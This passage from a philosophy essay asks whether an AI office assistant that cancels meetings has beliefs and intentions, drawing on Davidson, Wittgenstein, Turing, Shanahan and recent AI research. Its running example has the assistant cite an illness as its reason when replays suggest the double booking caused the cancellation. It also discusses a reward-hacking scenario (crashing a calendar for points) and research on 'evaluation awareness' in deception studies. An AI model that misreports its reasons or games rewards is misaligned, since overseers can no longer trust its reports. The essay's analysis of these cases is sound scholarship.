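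Davidson's aside about provenance foreshadows a more famous example in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), in which lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and happens to turn it into an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson denies that Swampman has any thoughts. Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and he can't mean *house* by "house", because he never learned the word from houses or from people talking about them.

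Swampman's problem is that he lacks a past in which things in the world shaped his use of words, not that he came about in an odd way. In "Representation and Interpretation", which Davidson published in the same period as "Turing's Test", he says that neither an object's origin nor its material makes a difference to whether it can think. Silicon would do, or reconstituted orange juice, if it could perform in the same ways. He adds that if he discovered that the philosopher Daniel Dennett was made of silicon chips, he would not change his mind about Dennett's mental powers. Art may be better off than Swampman, since he has already spent some time reacting to his surroundings when Davidson describes him.

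### Bringing the computer into the open

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a computer by having someone question both it and a person through terminals. If the questioner can't tell which is which, Turing saw no interesting reason to deny that the computer thinks. In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson agrees that a human interpreter is the only test for thought, but he argues that Turing's interpreter sees too little.

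If the computer's replies are good English and show an apparent knowledge of the world, Davidson accepts that thought, not accident, must be responsible for them. But the thought might be the programmer's. The programmer could have connected the words with things and then given the computer only rules for connecting words with other words. The computer would then mean nothing by its replies, even though they had a meaning. To rule this out, the interpreter has to use triangulation again, this time as a condition on evidence, by watching how the computer's words depend on objects and events that both of them can observe.

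Even that may not be enough. Davidson imagines a speaker who learned the word "dog" from *cogs*, creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't. He says "That's a dog" whenever a dog appears, but his word means cog. A computer might likewise have a camera and a program that together produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. If it has never encountered dogs, Davidson says, it can't mean *dog*, and there is no reason to think it means anything. "Thought and meaning require a history of a particular sort," he writes, though he admits it is unclear exactly what sort.

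Davidson concludes that a computer thinks only if a human interpreter could understand it, which is possible only if it physically resembles a person in important ways and has the right history. He says that nothing in the essay suggests that a computer might not think, so people who sometimes cite it as an argument that computers can't think are misreading it. He also thinks that thoughtfulness is probably a matter of degree, as it is in a growing child. The interpreter needs longer with a machine than with a person because she can't take its past for granted.

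### A model trained on what people wrote

Davidson more or less foresaw the case against language models. He allowed that knowledge of dogs would have played a role somewhere in the history of a computer that says "dog", but doubted that this would make the knowledge the computer's own. A model's training text contains what many people knew about dogs. One can say that these people connected the words to things, and the model learned only how their words go together.

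A defender of the model can answer that people learn much in this way too. Few of us have seen a platypus, and nobody alive remembers the Civil War, but we have beliefs about both because other people saw them and wrote about them. Davidson could reply that such knowledge depends on other words, which we learned by encountering the things they name. He says nobody understands a language without many connections between their use of its words and their own experience. A model that had received only text would have no words learned in this way.

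The office assistant isn't in quite that position, because it uses tools. It reads the calendar, cancels a meeting and finds the entry gone. The organiser looks at the same calendar. If she writes back "No, I meant the other meeting", she is responding both to the entry and to what the assistant did with it, and the assistant can then restore the first meeting and cancel the one she meant. The assistant, the organiser and the calendar form at least a small triangle, and an interpreter could observe all three. This triangle covers bookings far better than illness, since the assistant's only contact with the organiser's illness is a line in its records. So an interpreter who followed Davidson might credit the assistant with beliefs about double bookings some time before crediting it with the belief it gives as its reason, that someone is ill.

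It is harder to say how much history such exchanges provide. A child whose father corrects her about foxes remembers the correction. A model whose internal settings are fixed after training keeps a correction only as long as the text of the conversation, or a stored note about it, is in its input. Retraining a model on its users' corrections brings it closer to the child. Davidson's demand for physical resemblance is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because his reason for it was that interpreter and machine must be able to respond to the same things, and both can respond to a calendar. But he thought large differences in perception and movement would limit what we could understand.

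Coherence also counts. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that said birds have wings and a blackbird is a bird also said that blackbirds have wings. The models varied in coherence, and larger models were only somewhat more coherent. The most coherent was Claude Instant 1.2, a small and now outdated model. The researchers warn that such questions give only a limited view of a model's beliefs. Davidson's interpreter would want to know much more, such as whether a model's answers fit its later actions.

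Pro attitudes are harder to establish than beliefs. The assistant may write that it wants everyone's day to run smoothly, but someone who wanted that would probably have warned the client now waiting in the lobby. Even if the assistant cancels double-booked meetings because its users told it to keep the calendar in order, keeping order may be its own aim as well as theirs. An employee can make her employer's aim her own while she is at work, and Davidson counts a sense of duty as a pro attitude. Whether the assistant wants an orderly calendar depends on whether that desire makes sense of a wide range of things it does, including things nobody told it to do.

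Someone could also reject the demand for a history. Kuczynski, in *Davidson on Turing*, grants that having certain concepts requires causal contact with the things they are concepts of, but calls Davidson's inference from this to the need for such contact in all thinking "entirely fallacious". Perhaps a machine that has had no contact with dogs can't think about them, but it might still be able to think about prime numbers, with which no one has causal contact. Davidson would answer that we couldn't tell what the machine's number words meant unless it also used them to count things we can see. That is a good point about how we would find out what the machine thinks, but it doesn't obviously show that the machine has no thoughts about numbers.

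Davidson's conditions give us little reason to attribute beliefs to a model that only exchanges text with people, but reasonable grounds to attribute a few to one that works with people on things they can all observe. How strong those grounds are depends on how much history he would require, which he left open.

### Replaying the cancelled meeting

Suppose the assistant does have the relevant beliefs and wants to keep the calendar in order. It knew about both the double booking and the organiser's illness, and it gave the illness as its reason. Larry's friends can't send him back to last Tuesday without his wish for a haircut, but the assistant's developers can restore its records to their state before the cancellation, remove one of the facts and run it again to see whether it still cancels. They need to do this many times, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

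The figures below are invented to show how the test would work.

| What the records contain | Cancellations in 100 replays |
|---|---|
| Double booking and illness | 96 |
| Double booking only | 94 |
| Illness only | 8 |
| Neither | 3 |

Removing the organiser's illness lowers the number of cancellations by 2 if the room is double-booked and by 5 if it isn't. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. Removing the double booking lowers the number by 88 if the organiser is ill and by 91 if she is well. The 3 cancellations that occurred with neither fact present may be like muscle spasms, which are not actions.

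We can also estimate how many cancellations depended on each fact, if we assume that adding a fact never prevents a cancellation that would otherwise have happened. Of the 96 cancellations with both facts present, about 94 would have happened without the illness, so only about 2 depended on it. About 8 would have happened without the double booking, so about 88 depended on the double booking. If the cancellation that left the client in the lobby was typical, the assistant cancelled because the room was double-booked, and its message was false, though not necessarily a lie.

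The message could still be true if the assistant looks closely at a meeting only when there is a clash, and then cancels for the first good reason it finds, which that day was the illness. Without the illness, it would have cancelled because of the clash. The illness would then be like the discounted avocados that brought a man to the supermarket when he would have gone for yogurt anyway, and the figures in the table would be the same. To rule this out, the developers would have to examine what happened between the records and the cancellation, for example by altering the model's internal representation of the illness partway through a run.

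A philosopher who denies that reasons are causes can accept all these figures. Löhrer and Sehon asked what Mary would have done if asparagus had been unhealthy, and the replays test the same kind of counterfactual for the assistant. On their view, the results show what the cancellation was for, and no mental state needs to have caused it. They can also agree that the entry in the records caused the output, since a database entry is neither a belief nor a desire. A follower of Wittgenstein can treat the replays as further behaviour that corrects what the assistant said about itself. The replays therefore help to show which reason, if any, the assistant acted on, but they don't establish what makes a reason the one acted on.

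The replays also don't show that the assistant had a reason. A three-line script that cancels every double-booked meeting would score 100, 100, 0 and 0, a cleaner result than the assistant's, but nobody would credit it with a reason for anything. The replays are relevant to Davidson's causal condition, but they bear on action only when a system already meets his conditions on thought.

### When the hold runs out

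The replays also can't show whether the attitudes caused the cancellation in the right way. Suppose the assistant notices the double booking and starts to consider whether to cancel. The calendar deletes a disputed booking after sixty seconds, and the assistant is still deliberating when the meeting disappears. It had a reason to cancel, and having that reason caused the cancellation, but the assistant didn't cancel the meeting. It is in the same position as Davidson's climber, whose thought of letting go made his hands slacken.

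If the developers replayed this case without the double booking, the assistant would have nothing to consider, the hold would never start and the meeting would survive. The table could therefore look the same as before. A better check is how the assistant responds when something goes wrong. If it is carrying out a decision and the calendar returns an error, it should try again or tell someone, whereas if the hold merely ran out, nothing in the assistant will make up for a failed deletion. This capacity to compensate for failure is Frankfurt's idea of guidance, and developers can test for it far more easily in software than anyone could in the case of Davidson's climber.

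Engineers can also read the logs and see which component deleted the meeting. That settles this case, but it doesn't define "the right way" in general. An engineer will say that the right route runs from the model's decision through the cancel command to the calendar, because she built it that way. But another program might cancel meetings just as deliberately by a quite different route. The good routes are all ways for the program to carry out its decision, but the engineer can't explain in general what makes a route count as carrying out a decision, and neither could Davidson.

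### Fixing the outcome

Some computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to measure it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes, roughly, that an agent intended an outcome if, had that outcome been certain to happen anyway, doing something else would have been at least as good for the agent. This test guarantees a result that the system may have been acting for, whereas the replays remove a fact that it may have acted on.

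In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Say, with invented numbers, that the insurance pays 10,000 and the garage is worth 4,000 to him, so that the fire leaves him 6,000 better off. If the payment were certain to come anyway, leaving the garage alone would bring him 10,000, so he intended to get the payment. If the destruction of the car were certain anyway, leaving the garage alone would still bring him nothing, so he didn't intend to destroy it. In symbols, an agent who follows a policy π intends an outcome Y if some alternative policy π′ satisfies

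EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ with Y fixed as it would be under π),

where EU is the expected utility to the agent by its own lights. Sometimes an agent acts for several results, none of which would have been enough alone. The definition therefore allows Y to be a set of outcomes, but the set must contain nothing superfluous, or side effects would slip in.

Nobody can look up a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a second version that relies on behaviour, testing whether the system acts differently when the outcome is fixed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always does what is best for it, however its circumstances change, and switches actions only when it gains by doing so.

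The researchers tried this on GPT-4, a model from 2023. When a user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, the model told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, the model told him to chew the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that it had intended to get him medical attention. In another test, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". The model stopped hinting once the user had said "banana", but kept hinting if he said "apple".

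GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. The behavioural definition wrongly implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he mentioned C-4, or that mentioning C-4 changed which of its goals prevailed. Either way, the added sentence did more than make the outcome certain. The same worry applies to the ambulance example, since any new sentence can change what a model writes next. Ward and colleagues also say that their definition assumes a system that uses a causal model of its surroundings in a nearly optimal way, and that it is unclear how far this is true of language models.

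Their definition also doesn't solve the problem of deviant chains. They discuss an old case in which Louis, driving to his uncle's house to kill him, becomes so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. They say Louis didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. But suppose he recognises his uncle in the road, and this makes him lose control of the car. He still doesn't kill his uncle intentionally, but ignorance can no longer be the reason. The definition can exclude this case only on the ground that losing control wasn't one of his decisions, and it doesn't explain which events are decisions.

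*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* turned the test into multiple-choice questions. In one, a user says he has a headache and the model recommends a painkiller. The researchers then state that he has already taken one. The model counts as having intended to help only if it now chooses a different helpful answer. Within each family of models, larger ones scored higher, and the best, including GPT-4 and Claude Opus, scored almost perfectly. But any competent reader would stop recommending a painkiller to someone who has just taken one. The researchers connect the low scores of small models with weak reasoning, so a high score may show mainly that a model has followed the conversation.

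More recent proposals consider more than single answers. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, introduces measures of agency and an "intention quotient" for judging, after an autonomous system has caused harm, whether its behaviour was intentional. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, suggest averaging a system's scores, each from 0 to 4, for purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. They estimate that a hypothetical program that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision would score about 3. They call their test a proposal rather than a validated benchmark, intended to guide how closely people supervise a system, not to settle whether it has a mind.

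An average may be good enough for that purpose, but it would be a poor measure of intention in Davidson's sense. A system with no marks for coherence and full marks for everything else would score 3.2, which falls in the second-highest of five levels. Yet Davidson thinks that an interpreter who found no coherence at all would have no grounds for ascribing any purpose.

### Davidson's causes without his conditions

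Some recent work cites Davidson for the claim that beliefs and desires must cause an action, but uses a much weaker standard for having them. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, say they follow him on this point. Their example is a simulated creature in a T-shaped maze, where it may find cheese or get a shock. The program holds probabilities for the possible states of the maze, which they count as beliefs, and numbers that rank some observations above others, which they count as desires. It calculates the creature's next move from both. Because anyone can inspect each step, they regard the program as meeting Davidson's demand for a causal explanation.

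It does meet that demand, and more openly than any person could. But none of their three criteria (intentionality, rationality and explainability) requires language, an interpreter or past contact with cheese. If we swapped the labels "cheese" and "shock" throughout the program and left all the numbers unchanged, the creature would make exactly the same moves, but we would now describe it as seeking shocks. Davidson would say that its desire was for cheese only in the minds of the people who wrote the labels.

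Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, likewise summarises Davidson as holding that intentional action requires a pro attitude and a belief that both justify and cause the action, but doesn't mention what Davidson thought was needed to have either. The omission matters less for Fourie's argument, because he wants to separate legal agency from moral agency and doubts that any AI system meets the standard for moral agency.

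Davidson's 1963 essay never mentions triangulation, so a philosopher can consistently accept its account of acting for a reason and combine it with a different account of belief. The usual choice is the functional view, on which a state is a belief or a desire because of what it does in the system that has it. Fourie reports that Christian List counts anything as an intentional agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. The office assistant plausibly qualifies, since it keeps track of bookings and treats some arrangements as better than others.

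That may look too easy, because one could describe a thermostat the same way. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, therefore asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to see a system as an intentional agent. We have none for the three-line script, since its three lines explain everything it does. But we can predict hardly anything the assistant does unless we ask what it takes the situation to be and what it is trying to achieve. List also holds that a system controls its actions only if its attitudes make a difference to what it does, and we can use replays to test whether they do.

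Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, defends the functional view against the objection that language models merely predict the next word. She replies that this describes what developers train a model to do, not how the model does it. If the best way to predict words is to build an internal model of the world, and that model works in the system as our concepts work in us, then on the functional view the system understands those concepts. She cites studies in which researchers found internal states playing such roles, but acknowledges that they do not yet know how similar these states are to human thought. She considers it a harder question whether current models have aims and desires.

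Davidson and the functionalists agree that it doesn't matter what a thinker is made of, and both rely on what an observer can find out. They disagree about Swampman. His inner states play the same roles that Davidson's did, so on the functional view he has the same beliefs, or at least very similar ones. Davidson has to say that Swampman has no beliefs and therefore does nothing intentionally. On Davidson's account, when Swampman comes home in the dark and turns on the light, he has no reason for doing it, and it isn't even an action.

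That is hard to accept, and it counts in favour of the functional view. Davidson's best defence is that the strangeness wouldn't last, because after a few weeks of living in the house and talking to the neighbours, Swampman would have begun to acquire a history with light switches. Davidson could then allow that Swampman had begun to think about them. A similar argument could apply to an assistant that had spent a year arranging meetings with the same people, at least for thoughts about meetings.

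## What Wittgenstein's account implies for artificial systems

Davidson thought that a machine might have beliefs, and he described how an interpreter could find out whether it did. Wittgenstein made a few remarks in the *Blue Book* and the *Investigations* on whether machines can think. They concern what people mean when they say that a machine can't. The remarks mention thinking, wishing, seeing and pain but not intending, so applying them to the office assistant requires some further argument.

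### Toothache and endurance races

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein postpones the question "Could a machine think?" and asks instead whether a machine can have toothache. Most people will answer that it can't. Wittgenstein calls this a logical impossibility. People who give this answer aren't reporting what experience has shown about machines, as they would be if they said that an iron nail can't scratch glass.

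Later in the book he contrasts the question of whether a machine can think with one somebody might have asked a hundred years earlier, whether a machine could liquefy a gas. Anyone asking about gas would have known what success looked like and lacked only the machine. But the sentence "A machine thinks" seems "somehow nonsensical", as though someone had asked whether the number 3 has a colour.

Wittgenstein explains this kind of "can't" best in a passage about other people's pains. No human being can swim across the Atlantic because people aren't strong enough, but an endurance race has no goal because of how people have set up such races, and no runner can change that by training harder. If "a machine can't have toothache" is like the claim about the race, building a better machine won't refute it. But people can change the rules of a race, so two readers can agree about what kind of "can't"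 this is and still disagree about whether we could come to apply words like "toothache" to machines.

### Stones, flies and dolls

In §281 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein writes that we can say something has sensations, sees, is blind or is conscious only if it is a living human being or "resembles (behaves like)" one. In §284 he asks the reader to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations, and says one might as well ascribe them to a number. But when we look at a wriggling fly, he writes, the difficulty vanishes and pain "seems able to get a foothold".

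He treats thinking in the same way. "A machine surely cannot think" is not an empirical statement, because we say that something thinks only if it is a human being or like one (§360). What the thing is made of is irrelevant. He says that the human body itself surely comes as close as possible to being a machine (§359).

Wittgenstein adds that we also say that dolls think. He calls the use of "pain" for dolls a secondary one (§282), and asks us to imagine people who pitied only dolls. It is hard to see what their pity would consist in. A child who comforts her doll is copying what people do for someone who is hurt.

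Perhaps the assistant intends things only in the sense that a doll feels pain. One important difference is that a child playing with a doll decides whether it is in pain, and nothing the doll does can prove her wrong. But someone who thinks the assistant is about to cancel the three o'clock meeting can easily be wrong, and will find out if it cancels the four o'clock meeting instead.

### How much likeness is enough

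On a strict reading of these remarks, the word "intend" applies only to creatures that have living bodies, need things and have a place in human life. A toddler reaches for a biscuit because she is hungry, and her parents teach her to say what she wants. A program that needs nothing can't want anything, whatever sentences it writes. Wittgenstein remarks that a brake lever is a brake lever only together with the rest of the mechanism, and that apart from its support it isn't even a lever (§6). A strict reader can likewise say that the words "I intend to cancel the meeting" don't express an intention when they come from a program with no living body, no needs and no place in human life.

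An open reading starts from the premise that criteria belong to practices and that practices change. Wittgenstein compares language to an old city with new suburbs, such as the symbols of chemistry (§18). In the *Blue Book* he says that the phrase "thought takes place in our heads" has sense if we give it sense.

Wittgenstein's example is a diviner who claims to feel in his hands that there is water three feet underground. We know what "three feet" and "feel" mean, but we don't yet understand the combination. If he has learned by digging to connect certain feelings with depths, the difficulty disappears. If he says only that the words "three feet" spring to mind when his hands feel tense, that is also an explanation, and his claim then means exactly what the explanation has given it.

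An office could give sense to "the assistant intends to cancel the meeting" in a similar way. Suppose the staff find that when the assistant says it will cancel a meeting, the meeting normally disappears from the calendar, that the assistant tries again if the calendar returns an error, and that they can stop it by telling it not to. They then have a use for the sentence, though perhaps a more limited one than when they say it of a colleague.

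The stalking cat is a problem for the strict reading, because it has an intention without belonging to any human institution. A strict reader can stop requiring customs in simple cases and still require a body with needs. This is reasonable, since a cat's hunger helps us see the point of what it does. But a well-fed cat also stalks birds, and we judge its intention by its behaviour. An assistant that looks for another method when the first one fails behaves in a comparable way.

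The strict reader can reply that the likeness is very slight. A cat's stalking fits in with the rest of what it does, such as sleeping, fleeing from dogs and crying at the door. Without the assistant's words, we have only a series of changed calendar entries that would suit many different aims. Wittgenstein doesn't say how much likeness is enough. His parenthesis in §281 explains likeness as likeness of behaviour, which favours the open reading. That reading is also helped by the fact that the remark is about sensations, because people show toothache with their faces and hands but can make an intention plain by letter.

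Saying that the assistant has just what I have when I intend something explains nothing until we know what would count as its having that. Wittgenstein makes a parallel point in §350. We know what it means to say that it is five o'clock here, but we can't explain "It is five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as here, because we first have to settle when we would call it the same time. For the same reason, it doesn't help to insist that the assistant either has an intention or hasn't, just as I either have one or haven't.

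### Turing's prediction

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) came close to Wittgenstein when he called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion. But he predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak "of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

He was about half right, and somewhat early. People now say that a chatbot thinks the wrong man won Wimbledon, and their friends correct the chatbot's mistake without objecting to the word "thinks". But educated opinion remains divided, and anyone who claims in print that a chatbot thinks should expect to be contradicted.

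Even if the prediction had come completely true, a strict reader could say that "think" had merely acquired a second sense, as "mouse" did when people began to use it for a computer device. The new use of "mouse" dropped nearly everything that went with the old one. In contrast, people who say that the assistant intends to cancel a meeting may still expect to be able to ask it why, remind it or talk it out of cancelling. The more of these expectations they keep, the less plausible it is that they are using "intend" in an unrelated sense.

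Turing did not think that common usage could settle whether machines can think. If we looked there for the meaning of "think", he wrote, we would have to answer the question with something like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. Psychologists have since run surveys of roughly this kind, though to learn about people rather than machines.

### What people answer in surveys

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports a preregistered online study in which 975 people rated 26 entities, including AI systems. On average, they placed the AI systems' agency, which includes abilities such as planning and acting, between that of inanimate objects and that of ants. They rated ChatGPT's capacity to feel pleasure and pain about the same as a rock's.

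In the conference poster *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) reports a very different ranking from 529 people. They rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, though below adults. For experience they rated it below everything except robots. The two groups roughly agreed that ChatGPT feels little or nothing, but one put AI systems below ants for agency, while the other put ChatGPT above babies for thinking. These scales measure different things, since a system can be good at answering questions without doing much.

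The answers can also depend on what people have just watched. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment with 470 participants, some of whom watched one of three short videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video more readily credited the models with a wide range of mental capacities than those who saw either of the other videos. But Stone found no effect when he varied whether a news story described the models in human or computational terms.

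*Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) studied how people interpret a remark that doesn't fit the situation, such as praise for the weather in a downpour. When participants believed the remark came from an AI companion, they were less likely to take it as deliberate irony and more likely to think the AI had misunderstood. Two electrical brain responses that accompany the search for an intended meaning were also weaker. Both responses varied with how sincere and trustworthy a participant thought the AI was.

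These results are about people and don't show whether the office assistant intended anything. A five-minute film can't give a program intentions. Besides, surveys collect opinions about words, whereas the criteria for a word show in how people use it. A respondent may tick "no intentions at all" and an hour later ask the assistant why it cancelled her meeting and whether it is going to cancel the next one.

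Experts' usage isn't a safe guide either. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that researchers studying deceptive behaviour in AI often describe it in terms of beliefs and goals that their findings don't support. In one of its examples, researchers showed language models conversation transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. The models did better than chance, and the researchers called this "evaluation awareness". But a teacher who can tell exam scripts from homework isn't thereby aware of sitting an exam. We normally judge whether someone is aware of being tested by how she behaves during the test.

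Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, attribute part of the temptation to "linguistic pareidolia", in which people see a mind behind fluent sentences much as they see faces in clouds. Sentences such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" encourage this by putting the program in the place of a speaker. Freire and colleagues offer the alternative term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues, with some independence, the goals people set it. The term doesn't imply that the system has human-like intentions.

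Wittgenstein blamed many philosophical problems on misleading grammar, so he might have welcomed the diagnosis. The new term is also a sensible way to extend the language without changing how we use existing words. But we know that there is no face in the cloud because we know what it would be for a face to be there. Similarly, someone who calls the assistant's intention an illusion should be able to say what a real intention would look like.

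### Going to look at the pot

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, has done the most to apply the later Wittgenstein to language models in this way. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that when he denies that a model "literally" has beliefs, he means that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for a model in circumstances where we would use it of a person. He isn't making a claim about the model's hidden nature.

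Shanahan's example is a pot that may or may not be full of water. Someone who is asked about it can go over, look in and report what she found. Shanahan takes scenes like this, in which a person finds something out and changes what she says and does, to be the original home of the word "belief". A bare language model only assigns probabilities to the next piece of text and does nothing until someone builds it into a larger program. A simple chatbot does behave in some way, but it can't go and look at the pot. Systems that can take in pictures, fetch web pages or control a robot come closer, and with each such ability we need fewer reservations about using the word.

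The office assistant is some way up this scale. It can look at the calendar, but it can't look into the lobby.

In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) extends the treatment to intentions. He sees chatbots as playing characters who have beliefs and desires. But when an assistant makes a plan and carries it out by sending emails or buying things, he sees "little to distinguish role play from authenticity", since people receive the emails and the shop charges for the goods. He still denies that such a system literally has needs or desires of its own, even a desire to help. It has no body, no personal history and no memory of its own life, though he can imagine developers giving it a longer life and a lasting memory.

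Shanahan thus sides with the open reading about intentions and is much closer to the strict one about desires. This raises the question of whether a system can have intentions without desires. A clerk who cancels a meeting that means nothing to her still wants to keep her job, but if we keep asking why the assistant cancelled, we soon reach something that other people want. Still, this seems to bear more on what the cancellation was ultimately for than on whether the assistant meant to cancel, since the clerk's intention is her own even when every purpose behind it is her employer's.

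### The client in the lobby

What the host went by when his dinner guest got up to leave can guide us with the cancelled meeting too.

The host considered the quarrel that came before. The cancellation also fits what came before it, and so meets this criterion, because two groups had booked the same room and the staff had told the assistant to keep the calendar in order. If the assistant had deleted an undisputed meeting while drafting a letter, we would suspect a fault.

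The assistant only partly followed its action through. It checked that the entry had gone, but nobody warned the client. If a secretary forgot to warn a client, we would call her careless and still say that she had meant to cancel the meeting. So one client turning up in the lobby gives us little reason to deny that the assistant meant to cancel the meeting. If it happened every week, we might begin to doubt that the assistant was cancelling meetings rather than deleting lines from a list.

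The system does well on correction, since it fixes the mistake when the organiser writes that she meant the other meeting. It is unclear whether it would notice a mistake without her help, for example when the receptionist reports that a visitor has arrived for three o'clock.

People can ask the assistant why it cancelled, and it gives an answer that makes sense. How much that answer counts depends on whether the assistant sticks to it. Shanahan points out that a language model plays a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than one fixed character, and that a user can go back to an earlier point and get a different continuation. Suppose the organiser's deputy does this ten times and hears about the illness six times, the double booking three times and a fire drill once. People's explanations vary too, and replays of the cancellation could show which answer was right,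 but it would be odd to speak of *the* reason the assistant gives. It is therefore unclear whether the assistant meets this criterion.

Nobody holds the assistant to its answer. If the organiser turns out to be well, her manager will apologise to the client. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, regards this as the central fact about all exchanges with language models. On his view, only people decide whether what a model writes is correct and answer for it, and it counts for nothing until someone takes it up. He insists that more capable models won't change this, because committing to a claim means being in a position where others can challenge and penalise you, and no behaviour can show that a system is in that position.

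Wittgenstein observes that my right hand can put money into my left hand, and my left hand can write a receipt, but this isn't a gift because none of the usual consequences follow (§268). We may also ask what follows when the assistant writes the client an apology, since the assistant has no reputation to lose and owes her nothing.

The law currently takes a similar view. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that existing doctrines already attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable people or companies, as when employers are held liable for what their employees do at work. But nobody concludes from employers' liability that employees have no intentions, and the paper itself proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose.

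Nobody holds the cat to account for stalking the bird, so accountability, the criterion the assistant most clearly fails, isn't required for every intention. It matters when we rely on someone's word, as we do when we accept that the assistant cancelled *because the organiser was ill*. Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the position he describes, so he is closer to the open reading than his insistence on fixed conditions suggests.

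The last criterion concerns history. Deleting a line of text counts as cancelling a meeting only where people keep calendars, follow them and have authorised someone to change them. The office met these conditions, and the meeting really was cancelled: the organiser stayed in bed and the other group took the room. But a real cancellation doesn't prove an intention to cancel, since a ticket machine sells real tickets without intending to sell anything.

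The same gap appears in two arguments about the assistant's words. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) argues that talking with such a system is a genuine conversation, not just a simulation of one. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that a model's sentences can be meaningful even if it has no mental states, because its words belong to a language that already exists. Both may be right, but even if "She is ill" means that she is ill, and the organiser has a real conversation about it, it doesn't follow that the assistant meant to tell the organiser anything.

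It is also unclear whether the assistant meets the remaining criterion, having taken part in the practice itself. It learned from text in which many people cancel meetings, but Grindrod notes that "use" for Wittgenstein includes what people do besides talking, and that a collection of texts represents this poorly. The assistant has never waited in a lobby or taken a morning off for a meeting that didn't happen. But it now cancels meetings itself, and people correct those cancellations. The case that it meets the criterion should get stronger the longer it works there.

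On the open reading, the staff can reasonably say that the assistant meant to cancel the meeting, but they have much weaker grounds for accepting the reason it gives. On the strict reading, they can't reasonably do either.

### Points for a clear calendar

A system's training seems to offer a shorter way to find out what it wants. Developers often train a program by rewarding it, meaning that a higher score for an attempt makes similar attempts more likely later. One could say that the program wants whatever earns the reward.

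This repeats the mistake that Wittgenstein exposed with the apple and the punch. Suppose the developers give the assistant a point whenever a clash disappears from a practice calendar. One night the calendar crashes, all the entries vanish, and the assistant gets every available point. Nobody would say that it had wanted a crash. Saying that it wants what *usually* earns points doesn't help much, because it could get the same points by moving one meeting, deleting both, or finding a second room, and we can't tell from the score which of these it was trying to do.

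If the assistant later started looking for ways to crash the calendar, and tried a new one whenever the last had failed, we would have good grounds for saying that it wanted a crash, or the points. But those grounds would be its behavior, as with the cat. Reward may explain how the assistant came to have an aim, but not what the aim is. For example, a girl may learn to tidy her room through praise, and years later she may tidy it for the praise, because she likes it tidy, or out of habit.

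*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes agents that start without any language and develop signals while working together on a task. According to the paper, these signals satisfy Wittgenstein's criteria for a language game because the reward provides a public standard of correctness. The agents do have a check that the man who writes "S" in his diary lacks in Wittgenstein's example, since their score doesn't depend on what seems right to them.

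Yet a pair of agents can succeed by accident. One might send the signal it normally uses for a beam when it needs a slab, and the other might misread the signal and bring a slab. They would get their reward even though both made a mistake. If two human builders did this, a third could point out that "beam" was the wrong word. The paper's defenders can answer that such accidents are rare and that the agents' regular use sets the standard. But then regular use makes a signal correct, and the reward only helps to keep that use regular.

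### If everyone called it an agent

This account may seem to make agency depend on how we talk. If criteria belong to practices, and everyone in the office starts to say that the assistant intends things, the assistant would apparently become an agent without changing. Much more disturbingly, slaveholders sometimes spoke of slaves as tools, and the same reasoning would seem to lead to the monstrous conclusion that the slaves had no intentions.

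Wittgenstein considers a general form of this objection in §241, where a critic accuses him of letting human agreement decide what is true and false. He replies that people agree in the language they use, and that what they *say* in it is true or false. He then distinguishes describing a method of measurement from stating its results (§242). People had to agree on what a metre is, but that agreement doesn't settle how tall anyone is. Similarly, once it is clear what counts as intending to leave, the guests at a dinner can't settle by vote whether one of them intends to.

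This also answers the case of the slaveholders, who gave orders, punished disobedience and set guards against escape. In doing so they relied on the criteria for intention every day, so their description of enslaved people as tools was false by the standards of their own practice.

People can also have good reasons for changing their usage. Shanahan describes how people in Britain came to speak differently about octopuses. A report for the government set out eight criteria for sentience, drawn from behaviour and the nervous system, and concluded with high confidence that octopuses meet seven of them. In 2022 Parliament recognised octopuses in law as sentient. People had to learn a good deal about octopuses before this change, but they didn't need access to an octopus's inner experience. The participants who watched a video about AI companions changed their answers after learning far less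 about what language models do.

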